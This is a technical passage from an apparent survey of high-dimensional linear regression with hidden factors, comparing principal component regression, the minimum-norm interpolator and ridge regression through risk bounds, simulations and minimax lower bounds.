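The bound holds with probability at least 1 − c/n when the factors and noise don't have heavy tails and K is at most a constant times n/log n. For smaller η, the general version multiplies some terms by quantities such as 1 + δ/η.

The k/η and min(K, k) terms generalise the n/p and K/n terms of the interpolator's bound and follow from the same argument. The matrix that turns training responses into coefficients now has k nonzero singular values, none above 1/√(nη), so the squared noise coefficients sum to at most σ²k/(nη) on average.

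In the bias, β'(A'A)⁻¹β is again the squared length of the shortest coefficient vector that would recover the signal from noiseless features. Its product with δ is the penalty for learning from noisy features instead of the factors, and its product with ψ accounts for the signal that the projection removes.

For 16,000 features, δ is about 41 if we set its constant to 1. Standard formulas for the eigenvalues of large random matrices give the following approximate values.

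| Method | k | η | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR with ten components | 10 | 11,000 | 54 |
| Interpolator | 400 | 28 | 0 |

PCR fits only a few coefficients, all along directions with a large variance, so its k/η term adds only about 0.000002 to the bound. The interpolator fits 400 coefficients, most of them along directions that contain only noise, and its k/η term adds 1/28, or about 0.036. This is somewhat more than n/p = 0.025 because the bound uses the smallest variance for every direction. In general, the interpolator's η is at least of order tr(Σ_E)/n, so the term is at most of order σ²n/r_e(Σ_E), which is the same n/p term as before.

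The interpolator discards no principal components, but this gives it little advantage over PCR. Once PCR keeps all the factors, its ψ is of the same order as δ, which appears in both bounds.

### The bounds side by side

Bing and colleagues simplify the comparison by assuming that r_e(Σ_E) is of order p and that the smallest eigenvalue of A'A is at least of order p/K. Write L for λ₁(Σ_E)‖β‖². When p is larger than a constant times n, the excess risks are then at most of the following orders, apart from logarithms:

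PCR with K components: σ²K/n + LK/n + LK/p

Interpolator: σ²K/n + LK/n + σ²n/p.

LK/p is smaller than LK/n because p exceeds n, so the only real difference is the interpolator's σ²n/p. That term is no larger than σ²K/n, which both methods pay, once

p ≥ n²/K.

With 400 observations and ten factors, n²/K is 16,000. The running example has a larger ‖β‖² but also stronger loadings. These offset each other, so the same bounds apply with L = 1.

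Methods with bounds of the same order can still have different errors. The next table gives the sum of K/n, the gap to the oracle and, for the interpolator, n/p.

| p | PCR | Interpolator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.0275 | 0.1275 | 4.6 |
| 16,000 | 0.0256 | 0.0506 | 2.0 |
| 160,000 | 0.0251 | 0.0276 | 1.1 |

Bringing the difference down to 10 percent takes ten times as many features as n²/K.

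The table leaves out the bias term LK/n because it is loose for both PCR and the interpolator, and including a loose term of the same size in both bounds would make the two methods look more alike than they are. Bunea and colleagues had already bounded the risk of an idealised PCR that knows K and the true top K directions, and their bound has the same loose term. For Gaussian data with the example's loadings, we can calculate this idealised method's average excess risk exactly, because the method is least squares on ten variables, with the gap to the oracle acting as a little extra noise. For 16,000 features, the exact value is 0.0263, and the bound without constants is 0.051.

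For a fixed number of factors, doubling n quadruples the number of features the condition requires. A forecaster with 120 months of data and eight factors would need 1,800 series to reach n²/K, but the current FRED-MD database has 126.

PCR also works with much weaker factors than the older theory assumed. Stock and Watson require every eigenvalue of A'A to grow in proportion to p. For PCR to recover the right number of components, Bing and colleagues require only that the smallest eigenvalue exceed a constant times 1 + p/n, if the factor and noise variances are of order 1. With 16,000 features and 400 observations, 1 + p/n is 41. But the error is small only if the factors are well above this threshold, because at the threshold the bias term in the bound is as large as the signal. Bing and colleagues also allow K to grow with n.

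Bing and colleagues analyse Essential Regression, which uses more structure and can have a better bound than either. It estimates the loadings and uses them as the weights. It requires at least two features per factor that load on that factor alone. If the other features each depend on only a few factors, the LK/n term shrinks, and it nearly vanishes if there are few of these other features. When the loadings are dense, its bound can be worse than PCR's.

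### Choosing the number of components

The comparison so far assumes PCR uses the true K. In practice, the analyst must choose k from the data, often by looking for an "elbow", the point where the training eigenvalues drop to the noise level. Bing and colleagues study the rule that keeps every component whose eigenvalue is at least C₀δ, where C₀ is a constant above 1. In the example, the factor eigenvalues are above 11,000 and the noise eigenvalues are at most about 54, so the rule identifies all ten factors with almost any threshold in between.

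The rule's excess risk is at most of order

σ²(K + log n)/n + δβ'(A'A)⁻¹β,

even if it keeps fewer than K components. A factor that it misses has a training eigenvalue below C₀δ, so ψ is at most of order δ and the bias bound does not get worse.

But δ depends on the unknown noise covariance. Bing and colleagues therefore also analyse a rule that estimates the noise level along the way. It chooses the k that minimises

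(sum of squares left in **X** after removing its top k components) / (np − μk),

up to a cap that keeps the denominator positive. Each extra component lowers the numerator, and the penalty μ lowers the denominator. Some algebra shows that adding a component reduces the ratio exactly when the component's sum of squares is at least μ times the new ratio. Once the factors are gone, the ratio is close to the average noise variance of a single entry of **X**, so the rule sets its own threshold.

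With μ set to a constant times n + p, the rule provably achieves the same risk bound as the rule that knows δ. The proof requires r_e(Σ_E) to be at least of order min(n, p), so the feature noise cannot be concentrated in a few directions.

In the example, their argument guarantees that a μ of about 43,000, or 2.6(n + p), is safe. Each noise component has a sum of squares of at most about 21,000, and each factor component has more than 4 million, so the rule separates them easily. Bing and colleagues report that 0.25(n + p) worked well in their simulations. Under the formula as printed, that choice would always keep every component, because keeping them all makes the numerator zero while the denominator stays positive, so their code presumably scaled μ differently.

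An analyst can also use the data to choose between methods. Bing and colleagues fit every candidate on half of the observations and keep the one with the smallest squared error on the other half. With M candidates, the excess risk of the selected one is at most slightly more than a constant times the best candidate's, plus a term of order log(nM)/n. This term also grows with the worst candidate's excess risk if that risk exceeds σ². An interpolator near the peak of its risk would be such a candidate, and the peak is at p = n/2 here because each candidate is fitted on only half of the observations.

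### Too few components and too many

Leaving out a strong factor greatly increases the excess risk of PCR. In the running example, each factor contributes 1 to the variance of the signal, so PCR has an excess risk of about 1 with nine components, compared with 0.026 with ten.

An unnecessary component adds very little excess risk when p is much larger than n. The components after the tenth are noise directions, along which the training data have a sum of squares of about p. Each one's coefficient therefore has a variance of about σ²/p, and the features vary along that direction with variance 1 on new data. With 16,000 features, one extra component adds about 0.00006 to the excess risk, and ten add about 0.0006. Keeping all 390 extra components turns PCR into the interpolator and adds 390/16,000, or about 0.024. The n/p term is thus the total excess risk added by the n − K components that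 PCR leaves out.

Extra components would add more excess risk if the analyst knew the true directions. Along a fixed noise direction of variance 1, the 400 training observations have a sum of squares of only about 400, so each unnecessary coefficient adds about 1/400, or 40 times as much as with estimated components. With 390 true directions, the formula for least squares gives an excess risk of 390/9, or about 43, while PCR with 390 estimated components stays below 0.05. The estimated directions are those along which the training noise happens to be largest, and when feature noise is large, small coefficients can reproduce the response noise. Results for known directions, such as those of Xu and Hsu (2019) on how the average risk changes with the number of retained variables, may therefore exaggerate the harm from keeping too many.

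Liao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-order PCA*, found the same asymmetry in a related problem. They estimate the effect of a treatment on an outcome after using principal components to remove hidden factors that influence both. In one simulation, with three factors, 200 features and 100 observations, their test statistic should have had a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation was 4.25 with two components, 1.06 with three, 1.12 with twelve and 1.28 with thirty.

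Liao and colleagues prove that the extra components are nearly orthogonal to the loadings, so they remove almost nothing that matters. The theorem allows only a bounded number of extra components and assumes that n and p grow in proportion without being nearly equal. It concerns tests about a treatment effect, so it is only indirect evidence about prediction error. But the advice they draw from it, to choose slightly more components than a selection rule suggests, is consistent with the calculation above.

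Adding components did not make up for weak factors. In a version with 400 observations where only about 12 percent of the loadings were nonzero, the standard deviation was 1.83 with three components and 1.82 with twelve.

### Simulations

Bing and colleagues simulated data with 300 observations and five factors, and increased the number of features from 100 to 5,000. The loadings were random and dense, the response noise had variance 1, and the variance of the feature noise ranged from 1 to 3 across features. They compared PCR, the interpolator, ridge regression and the LASSO, which is least squares with a penalty proportional to the sum of absolute coefficients. They chose the penalties for ridge and the LASSO by cross-validation, which tests each candidate penalty on observations held out of the fit.

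PCR had the lowest error at every p, and both rules for choosing the number of components always found all five factors. The other methods also generally improved as p grew, except that the interpolator and ridge did badly near p = 300. Below about 1,000 features, both were worse than PCR and the LASSO. The LASSO stopped improving at about 2,500 features, while the interpolator and ridge kept improving and reached errors that Bing and colleagues describe as similar to PCR's.

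With 5,000 features, K/n is 0.017 and n/p is 0.06, so the interpolator's error from fitting noise is more than four times that of PCR. Even this many features is well below n²/K, which is 18,000 for this design. Both errors are small compared with those near the peak, so the curves can look similar even though their ratio is still large.

At large p, cross-validation chose ridge penalties close to zero, which made ridge almost identical to the interpolator. Bunea and colleagues also found that ridge and the interpolator converged in their simulations, and they suggest that the best penalty tends to zero in this setting. The cross-validated penalties are consistent with that suggestion, but they do not rule out a benefit from a small positive penalty.

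The ranking changed when the factors were weak. With 500 features, ridge predicted best when the loadings were scaled down until the signal-to-noise ratio ξ was below 2, and PCR predicted best at higher ratios. The penalised rule also began to find all five factors at a ξ of about 2, while a rule based on the ratios of successive eigenvalues did so only above 4. In theory, the threshold is a constant times 1 + p/n, where 1 + p/n is 2.7 here. Below the threshold, both rules chose too few components, but the resulting loss was small for the penalised rule, as the bound for missed weak factors suggests.

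Bunea and colleagues increased K from 12 to 69, n from 41 to 573 and p from 16 to 7,215 together. They used dense random loadings, unit variances and a β with every entry equal to 1. The interpolator's error had the usual peak at p = n, but the errors of PCR, ridge and the LASSO did not. PCR avoids the peak because it discards the directions with tiny training variance, whose coefficients become very large when p = n. In *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression* (2024), Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön also studied PCR with a few high-variance directions.

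Beyond the peak, the errors of the interpolator and ridge approached that of PCR. At the last point, n²/K is about 4,760, so p ends above the threshold in this experiment, unlike in the other. K/n is 0.12 and n/p is 0.08 there, so the interpolator's error from fitting noise should be about 1.7 times PCR's. Always predicting zero has an excess risk of 69 at the same point, so the difference of 0.08 between the interpolator and PCR is hard to see on a scale that includes 69.

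The LASSO did worse in this experiment because the best coefficients were not sparse. With dense loadings, thousands of features each carry a little information about the factors, and the LASSO sets most of their coefficients to zero. Bunea and colleagues also ran a version that suits the LASSO, in which each factor affected only one feature, with a loading of √p, and the remaining features were pure noise. The best linear predictor then uses only K features, 69 of the 7,215 at the last point. Here the LASSO and PCR had about the same error at large p, and both did slightly better than the interpolator and ridge. The interpolator's excess risk still fell towards zero, even though nearly all the features were noise.

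These experiments support using the interpolator as a method without tuning parameters when p is very large. They include no example with strong factors in which it beats PCR, and Bunea and colleagues state that they do not claim it does.

### When no number of components is enough

PCR can lose much of the signal even with the right number of components. Feature noise adds variance to every direction of the training data, including those that PCR keeps. When p is much larger than n, the added variance is about tr(Σ_E)/n, or 40 for the example with 16,000 features. PCR divides by the inflated variance, so its coefficients are too small. Zhao (2026), in *De-floored Principal Component Regression*, shows that it keeps roughly a share

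s/(s + a)

of the true coefficient, where s is the variance that a strong direction would have without the added variance a, which Zhao calls the floor.

This is the same shrinkage that affects the interpolator, where the weak directions act as a ridge penalty on the strong ones. Dropping the weak components after computing the eigenvectors does not remove the shrinkage, because the eigenvalues that PCR keeps already include the floor.

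The floor hardly matters when every feature depends on the factors. In the example, s is about 16,000, so PCR keeps 99.75 percent of each coefficient. Zhao places the analysis by Bing and colleagues in this regime. But if a factor affects only 40 of the 16,000 features, with loadings of 1, then s is about 41 and PCR keeps only about half of the coefficient. The resulting loss is 27 percent of the signal's variance, according to Zhao's limiting formulas for a single strong direction.

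Changing the number of components does not help. With fewer components PCR discards the signal altogether, and with more it still divides by the same inflated eigenvalue. For Gaussian features, Zhao proves that PCR loses at least a fixed fraction of the signal's variance at every k if the signal lies in the strong directions and the floor is nearly equal in all directions and comparable to the variance of the strong ones.

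The remedy is to estimate the floor as the average of the eigenvalues that PCR discards, and subtract it from each eigenvalue that PCR keeps. With 40 affected features, this reduces the loss from 27 percent to about 2.6 percent, close to the 2.5 percent that the best possible subtraction would give. Zhao credits Dicker and Foster (2013) with an earlier version for a single factor.

Subtracting the floor adds little error because it enlarges the coefficients on the weak directions only slightly. The floor depends on the sum of the weak variances, while the added error depends on the sum of their squares, which can be small even when the sum is large if there are many tiny variances. In the example, the floor is 40/41 of the strong variance, but the added error is only 16,000/(400 × 41²), or about 2.4 percent of the signal's variance.

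Zhao's simulation had six strong directions, a floor of 1 and strong variances from 0.8 to 1.8. The variance of the signal in the strong directions was 1. The corrected method used six components and was compared with the best PCR fit using zero to twelve components. Its excess risk was 0.06 lower with 45 observations and 302 weak directions, and 0.18 lower with 180 observations and 2,415 weak directions.

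The correction works only when there are many more weak directions than observations. Otherwise, the floor varies too much between directions for one number to describe it. In a simulation with 1.25 weak directions per observation and a strong direction that barely stood out, PCR, with or without the correction, did about as badly as ignoring the strong direction.

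## Since 2020: ridge regression and whether the n/p cost can be tuned away

Ridge regression can reduce the excess risk from the n/p term because its penalty λ shrinks the coefficients that fit noise, but it also shrinks the factors' coefficients. In the running example with 400 observations, ten factors and 4,000 features, the n/p term adds 0.1 to the interpolator's excess risk, and the right penalty removes about 95 percent of that.

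### The penalty already in the features

The interpolator has λ = 0, but feature noise gives it a penalty anyway. In the example, ten strong directions have variance p + 1 and the other p − 10 have variance 1. Let **W** be the n × 10 table of the training data's coordinates along the strong directions, scaled to variance 1, and let **F** hold the coordinates along the weak ones. Then

**XX**' = (p + 1)**WW**' + **FF**'.

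When p is much larger than n, **FF**' is close to p times the identity matrix. If we put this into the ridge formula, the fitted coefficients on the strong coordinates become approximately

**W**'(**WW**' + tI)⁻¹**y**,  where t = 1 + λ/p.

This is ridge regression on the strong coordinates with penalty t. At λ = 0 the penalty is 1, which corresponds to a penalty of about p on the original features. Each strong coordinate has a training sum of squares of about n, so the fit multiplies its coefficient by n/(n + t). The interpolator therefore retains 400/401 of the signal, whether p is 4,000 or 160,000.

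This relies on the noise being spread evenly over many directions. With only 4,000 features, the eigenvalues of **FF**' still vary severalfold, so "about p" is a rough approximation.

### The best penalty in the example

The bounds of Tsigler and Bartlett give the error for any λ. In the example the weak variances add up to about p, each strong variance is about p, and the squared coefficients of the best linear predictor add up to about K/p. Substituting these values and dropping constants gives an error, beyond the usual σ²K/n, of about

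σ²n/(pt²) + Kt²/n².

The first term is the earlier n/p term divided by t², and the second is the bias. This is a calculation from the bounds, not a theorem about the example. It also assumes Gaussian data and measures error relative to the best linear predictor, so error relative to the oracle also includes the gap between the oracle and that predictor.

At λ = 0 the bias is K/n², or 0.00006, far below the K/n in Bunea and colleagues' theorem. The interpolator shrinks each factor's coefficient by a fraction of about 1/n, and squaring that error gives a bias of about 1/n² per factor.

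So at λ = 0 the two terms are badly out of balance, 0.1 against 0.00006. Their product doesn't depend on t, which means that their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at

t² = σn^(3/2)/√(pK),

and the sum is then 2σ√(K/(np)). With 4,000 features the best t² is 40, so λ is about 21,300 and the extra error falls from 0.1 to 0.005. The next table adds K/n and the gap to the oracle, to allow a comparison with PCR.

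| p | Best λ | Interpolator | Ridge with best λ | PCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 21,300 | 0.1276 | 0.0325 | 0.0275 |
| 16,000 | 55,600 | 0.0507 | 0.0281 | 0.0256 |
| 160,000 | 242,000 | 0.0276 | 0.0259 | 0.0251 |

The calculation drops constants, but it agrees closely with standard random-matrix formulas, which keep them. For 4,000 features, those formulas give an excess risk of 0.140 for the interpolator and 0.032 for ridge regression with the best penalty, which is about 22,000.

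The interpolator needed n²/K features, or 16,000, before its n/p term fell to K/n. With σ² = 1, tuned ridge needs only 4n/K, or 160, for its extra error to be that small, and any over-parameterised problem with 400 observations has more than 160 features. Ridge doesn't quite match PCR because it applies the same penalty to signal and noise directions, and a penalty that shrank the noise further would also shrink the signal too much.

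The penalty λ only has to be of the right order of magnitude. With 4,000 features, any λ between about 9,000 and 45,000 keeps the extra error below 0.01, but a λ of 100 changes t from 1 to 1.025 and removes only 5 percent of the n/p term.

### Why simulations chose penalties near zero

These numbers seem to conflict with the simulations by Bing and colleagues, in which cross-validation chose penalties close to zero at large p, and with the suggestion by Bunea and colleagues that the best penalty tends to zero.

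Part of the conflict may be about units. A λ of 21,300 is only 1.3 percent of the training data's sum of squares along each factor direction, which is about np, or 1.6 million. The best λ grows as features are added, but its ratio to p falls, from 5.3 at 4,000 features to 1.5 at 160,000. The penalty therefore tends to zero when it is measured against the variance of the features. A search confined to small values of λ would also find almost no difference between ridge and the interpolator.

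The gain is also easy to miss on a plot. At the last point of the larger simulation by Bunea and colleagues, the same calculation gives a best λ of about 24,600 and a gain of about 0.07, whereas predicting zero has an excess risk of 69.

Sampling error in cross-validation is a weaker explanation. In Bing and colleagues' design with 300 observations and 5,000 features, tuning could gain at most about 0.06, and cross-validation would estimate that gain with a standard error of roughly 0.03. It would sometimes pick a poor penalty, but it should not repeatedly choose one near zero. I think units and the search range are likelier explanations. Rerunning these designs with penalties up to several times p would settle the question.

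### Gene data and negative penalties

Another reason a penalty near zero can work best on real data is that the implicit penalty is already strong enough. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, predicted ten clinical measurements for 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes in their livers. With 50 randomly chosen genes, a positive penalty clearly gave the lowest cross-validation error. With all the genes, the smallest penalty they tried gave the lowest error for five of the ten measurements. For four others the best penalty was larger, but a penalty near zero did almost as well.

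They tried only positive penalties on these data, so the experiment shows that explicit shrinkage can be useless but leaves open whether a negative penalty would have been better. They tested this in a simulation, again with 64 observations. Every feature had its own noise of variance 1 plus a shared component of variance 0.1. The response depended equally on all the features, with a signal variance of 10 and a noise variance of 1. The best penalty was positive with 50, 75 or 150 features. Beyond about 600 features it was negative, and at 1,000 it was −150.

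A negative λ cancels part of the implicit penalty, which is far too strong in this simulation. On the scale of a factor with variance 1, the implicit penalty is the feature-noise variance divided by the shared variance, or 10. The best penalty for ridge regression on the factor itself is σ² divided by the signal variance, or 0.1. A positive λ reduces the error from fitting noise in the weak directions, but once there are enough weak directions, that error is so small that reducing it doesn't make up for the extra shrinkage of the signal.

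A negative penalty reduces the excess risk only slightly, though. At 1,000 features, the random-matrix formulas reproduce the best penalty of about −150 and give an excess risk of 0.243 at that penalty, compared with 0.257 for the interpolator. They also give about 570 features as the point where the best penalty changes sign, close to the simulated value. The bounds without constants give about 280, so they are a rough guide to that point.

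For the running example, the bounds put the change of sign at

p = σ²n³/K,

which is 6.4 million features. Even that is too low. The calculation holds σ²K/n fixed, but shrinking the factors' coefficients also slightly reduces the noise in them. With σ² = 1 and a signal variance of 1 per factor, the ideal penalty on the factors is exactly 1, the same as the implicit one. There is no excess shrinkage to cancel, so the best λ stays positive however many features there are. If σ² were 0.1, the implicit penalty would be ten times too strong, and the best λ would turn negative at about 720,000 features.

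Tsigler and Bartlett also analyze negative penalties for a covariance with K equal strong variances and many equal weak ones. If n/p is much smaller than K/n, a negative λ can cancel most of the implicit penalty without changing the order of the variance term. This reduces the bias substantially, and their lower bound for λ = 0 shows that the improvement can be real. The reduction matters when the response noise is so small that bias dominates. In the running example, the bias is only 0.00006.

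### Where the signal has to lie

Both the factor model and the rat simulation put the signal in the high-variance directions. In *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, Wu and Xu (2020) worked out how the best penalty depends on where the signal lies when n and p grow in a fixed ratio. The variance term of the risk always falls as λ rises, so a negative penalty can only help by reducing the bias.

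If the true squared coefficients tend to be larger along high-variance directions, raising λ from zero increases the bias, so the best λ is negative when the response noise is low enough. If they tend to be larger along low-variance directions, the best λ is positive even without response noise. If the size of the coefficients is unrelated to the variance along each direction, the best λ is the noise variance divided by the average squared coefficient, in suitable units.

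Earlier theory had found only positive penalties because it assumed either uncorrelated features or coefficients pointing in a random direction. Both assumptions rule out the alignment that makes a negative penalty useful. Wu and Xu also prove that the best penalty is never negative when p is below n, where there is no comparable implicit penalty to cancel.

Their theorems require the eigenvalues of the feature covariance to stay between fixed positive limits. Factors whose variance grows with p violate this condition, so the theorems explain the sign but do not give the crossover for the running example.

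They also let the penalty differ between directions. The best penalty on each direction is inversely proportional to the signal's mean squared coefficient in that direction. In the limit, this suggests an infinite penalty on directions without any signal. Under the factor model, the weak directions are the ones without signal, so the result would be PCR with a little ridge shrinkage on the components it keeps. That would remove the n/p cost entirely, but the analyst would have to know or estimate which directions are strong, which ridge with a single λ does not require.

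### Limits on negative penalties, and a simpler correction

A negative penalty can make ridge predictions blow up, because the ridge formula inverts **XX**' + λI, which becomes singular when λ reaches minus the smallest eigenvalue of **XX**'. Kobak and colleagues saw this when predicting handwritten digits as numbers from 0 to 9, using 64 training images and 2,000 random wave-like features. The best penalty was about −80 when averaged over the 80 of 100 training sets whose smallest eigenvalue was above 100. In the other 20, the error diverged at some penalties between −100 and 0.

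When p exceeds n, the solution with a negative λ also no longer minimises the penalised training error, which now has no minimum. The coefficients can grow without limit along directions absent from the training data, which leaves the training error unchanged while the negative penalty term keeps falling. *A Ridge Too Far* (Kim and Oh, 2025) avoids the problem by requiring a sample covariance without zero eigenvalues. Its theory therefore doesn't apply to the interpolator, but to cases where p is at most n and an analyst has already shrunk the coefficients too much.

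*Shrinkage to Infinity* (Freeman, 2025) corrects excess shrinkage more simply, by multiplying all the interpolator's coefficients by a constant above 1. This works well in the earlier example with one strong direction and 100,000 weak ones, where the interpolator keeps only half of the signal. Doubling its coefficients restores the signal and quadruples the excess risk from noise, which was only 0.004. The total excess risk falls from about 0.25 to roughly 0.02.

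The best negative penalty gives only about 0.06 under the ridge approximation. It has to cancel most of the implicit penalty. Doing so inflates the coefficients in the weak directions much more than the coefficient in the strong direction, whereas multiplication inflates them all equally.

Freeman proves that inflation helps for Gaussian features when p/n grows without limit, provided the signal is sufficiently aligned with the high-variance directions. In one such case, n strong directions hold all of the signal and a share q of the total variance, with q at most 1/8. The best multiplier is then about 1/q when q is small and the response noise is not too large. A variant sums interpolators fitted to separate batches of the data and estimates the multiplier from a held-out batch. Under stricter conditions, the excess risk of this sum tends to zero with rescaling but not without it.

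Inflation gave a slightly lower error than the best negative penalty on the digit data (p-value 0.03), but it didn't help on the rat data. Freeman describes the original ridge result on the rat data as showing that a positive penalty was useful, but that description is accurate for only some of the ten measurements.

In the running example, the best multiplier is about 0.99. The interpolator already keeps 99.75 percent of the signal, and its remaining problem is fitted noise, which a multiplier above 1 would amplify.

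The best penalty can also be negative because the new data differ from the training data. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) studies this case. According to Freeman's summary, it finds that the best penalty can be negative even when the training features are uncorrelated, and even when p is below n. The n/p comparison here assumes that the new and training data come from the same population.

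### Adding columns of pure noise

If weak features act as a penalty, an analyst could add some on purpose. Kobak and colleagues prove that this reproduces ridge regression exactly in the limit. Adding q columns of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance λ/q to any data set adds a random matrix to **XX**'. Each entry of that matrix is a sum of q independent terms, with mean λ on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, so by the law of large numbers the matrix tends to λI as q grows. The minimum-norm interpolator's coefficients on the original features therefore tend to the ridge coefficients with penalty λ.

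The predictions converge as well, because random columns with tiny variance add almost nothing to the prediction for a new observation. In a simulation with 64 observations and 50 real features, the best λ was 31, and adding about 200 random columns came very close to matching it.

Ullah and Welsh (2024), in *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models*, object that such columns don't occur in practice unless an analyst constructs them. The common advice to rescale every feature to variance 1 would undo that construction. Irrelevant features with variance 1, however, are common in real data.

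Suppose the running example gains 36,000 such columns, for 40,000 features in all. The implicit penalty rises from about 4,000 to 40,000. The noise term falls from 0.1 to 400/40,000 = 0.01 and the bias rises from almost nothing to 0.006, so the extra error falls from 0.1 to 0.016.

An explicit penalty of 36,000 does better, with an extra error of 0.007. The difference of 0.009 comes from the random values that the added columns take on new observations. An analyst who knows which columns are random can remove this difference by fitting the interpolator with them and dropping their coefficients before predicting.

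The table shows how the excess risk changes as columns are added. It uses the ridge approximation and leaves out the K/n term, which never exceeds 0.025. For comparison, predicting zero has an excess risk of 10.

| Noise columns added | Share of signal kept | Noise term | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 36,000 | 97.6% | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 196,000 | 88.9% | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| 1,596,000 | 50% | 0.0003 | 2.5 |

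Adding about 33,000 noise columns works best, and beyond roughly 170,000 the interpolator does worse than it did without any. The noise starts to overwhelm the signal when the number of noise columns becomes comparable to np, because np is the sum of squares of the training data along each factor direction. Here np is large enough to allow many noise columns, but only because all 4,000 original features carry information about the factors.

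Without shared factors, extra columns can help much less. Ullah and Welsh simulated 50 observations with 25, 50 or 75 relevant features, all uncorrelated and with the same variance as the noise columns. With 25 relevant features, the best model contained no noise columns. With 50, a model containing all the relevant features has p = n, where the error peaks, and adding noise columns moved the fit away from that peak. With 75, the lowest error again came beyond p = n.

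For uncorrelated features, an exact formula gives the excess risk. In the weaker-signal setting, where the squared coefficients add up to 1 and σ² is 0.25, adding 25 noise columns to 75 relevant features lowers the excess risk from 0.85 to 0.76. With 25 relevant features, ordinary least squares has an excess risk of 0.26, and adding any number of noise columns raises it. In every case, as more noise columns are added, the coefficients shrink to zero and the error approaches that of predicting zero.

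Ullah and Welsh get the same shrinkage from noise observations, which are extra rows with random features and a response of zero. These pull the coefficients towards zero even when p is small. Ridge regression then shrinks them again, so its best penalty can be negative even with fewer features than observations. Wu and Xu's result assumes that every row follows the same regression model, so the two findings don't conflict.

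## Since 2022: comparison with the best rate any method can achieve

PCR and well-tuned ridge regression both beat the interpolator in the running example, but some other method might do much better than all three. A minimax lower bound is a value that no method's worst-case excess risk can go below over a class of problems, such as all factor models with given n, p and K and limits on the noise and the signal. A method is rate-optimal if the upper bound on its worst-case excess risk matches this value up to constants.

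### How to prove a lower bound

The proof has to cover every possible method. One approach is to assume that the true coefficients come from a known probability distribution and replace each method's worst case with its average over that distribution. The worst case is at least as bad as the average, and the method with the best average is often easy to find.

Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, applied this approach to regression on K ≤ n observed features. If the coefficients are independent normal variables with variance τ² and the noise is also normal, the best method is ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/τ². As τ grows, the penalty approaches zero and ridge regression approaches ordinary least squares. Therefore, no method can have a lower worst-case excess risk than least squares.

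For Gaussian features, that excess risk is the familiar σ²K/(n − K − 1). Mourtada also proves that for any other feature distribution it is at least

σ²K/(n − K + 1).

The proof uses leverage, which is how much an observation's fitted value moves when its response increases by 1. The leverages of n + 1 observations add up to K, so their average is K/(n + 1). The minimax excess risk is σ² times the average of ℓ/(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the leverage of one of these observations. Because ℓ/(1 − ℓ) is convex, its average is at least K/(n − K + 1), its value at the average leverage. With 400 observations and ten features, the resulting lower bound on the risk is 0.02558σ² and the minimax risk for Gaussian features is 0.02571σ², so Gaussian features are almost the easiest case.

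Another approach is to construct many problems that call for different predictions but produce such similar data that no method can reliably tell them apart. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, then gives a lower bound. This approach applies more widely but often gives loose constants, as Mourtada points out.

When there are more features than observations and the coefficients can take any value, the minimax excess risk is infinite. The training data contain no information about the coefficients in some directions, and the signal in those directions can be arbitrarily large. The minimax risk is therefore a useful benchmark for over-parameterised regression only if the class of problems limits the signal, as a factor model with bounded β does.

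### The benchmark for the linear factor model

Bing and Wegkamp (2022), in *Optimal Discriminant Analysis in High-Dimensional Latent Factor Models*, wrote that they knew of no minimax lower bound for linear regression with hidden factors. But for Gaussian data, such a bound follows from Mourtada's argument in two steps.

First, suppose the analyst also knows the loadings and the hidden factors of all n training observations. This extra information cannot raise the best achievable error. Because the response depends only on the factors, the training features provide no further information, and the problem becomes an ordinary K-dimensional regression. Having to estimate β still adds error of order σ²K/n.

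Second, an analyst who sees only the features X of the new observation would incur the measurement error derived earlier, the gap between the best linear predictor and the oracle, even if they knew β exactly. For Gaussian data, this error is independent of the error in learning β, so the two add.

In the running example, suppose that the entries of β are independent standard normal variables. The average excess risk of any method is then at least

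p/(p + 1) · K/(n + 1) + K/(p + 1).

The table compares this value with the earlier approximations for PCR and the interpolator.

| p | Lower bound for any method | PCR | Interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.0274 | 0.0275 | 0.1275 |
| 16,000 | 0.0256 | 0.0256 | 0.0506 |
| 160,000 | 0.0250 | 0.0251 | 0.0276 |

There is almost no room to improve on PCR here, and n/p accounts for nearly all of the difference between the interpolator and the lower bound.

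### Which terms have a counterpart

The general bounds give the same picture. When p is well above n, the feature noise is spread evenly and the smallest eigenvalue of A'A is of order p/K, the orders are, apart from logarithms:

Interpolator: σ²K/n + LK/n + σ²n/p

Lower bound for any method: σ²K/n + LK/p,

where L is λ₁(Σ_E)‖β‖², as before.

The interpolator's upper bound and the lower bound both contain σ²K/n. The interpolator's bias term LK/n, which also appears in PCR's bound, is larger than the measurement error LK/p, but it is at most of order σ²K/n if L is at most of order σ². Only σ²n/p has no counterpart in the lower bound. A tighter proof could not remove it, because every exact fit has an error of at least that order.

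So when L is at most of order σ², the interpolator is rate-optimal if p is at least of order n²/K. With fewer features it can still be consistent, but its excess risk falls more slowly than the best possible rate. Suppose K stays at 10 and p grows like n^1.5. With 10,000 observations, n/p is 0.01 and K/n is 0.001, so the interpolator's error from noise is 11 times the unavoidable part. With a million observations the ratio is 101, although both errors tend to zero as n grows.

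If K instead grows like √n, n/p and K/n fall at the same rate, so the interpolator is rate-optimal. More factors help the interpolator in this comparison only because they make the problem harder for every method.

The match depends on several assumptions, including Gaussian data. Without Gaussian data, a non-linear predictor may avoid most of the measurement error. In the earlier example with a single coin-flip factor, the best linear predictor has a gap of 1/101 when there are 100 features, feature noise of variance 1 and β = 1, but the sign of the features' average reveals the factor almost perfectly. The lower bound still holds for any class of problems that includes the Gaussian ones, because it concerns the worst case.

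The simple formula for the measurement error, β'Σ_Zβ/ξ, also requires the noise and signal to be well-conditioned, as Bing and colleagues assume. If one of the 4,000 features in the running example has a noise variance of 100, the formula gives 0.25, but the true gap is still about 0.0025.

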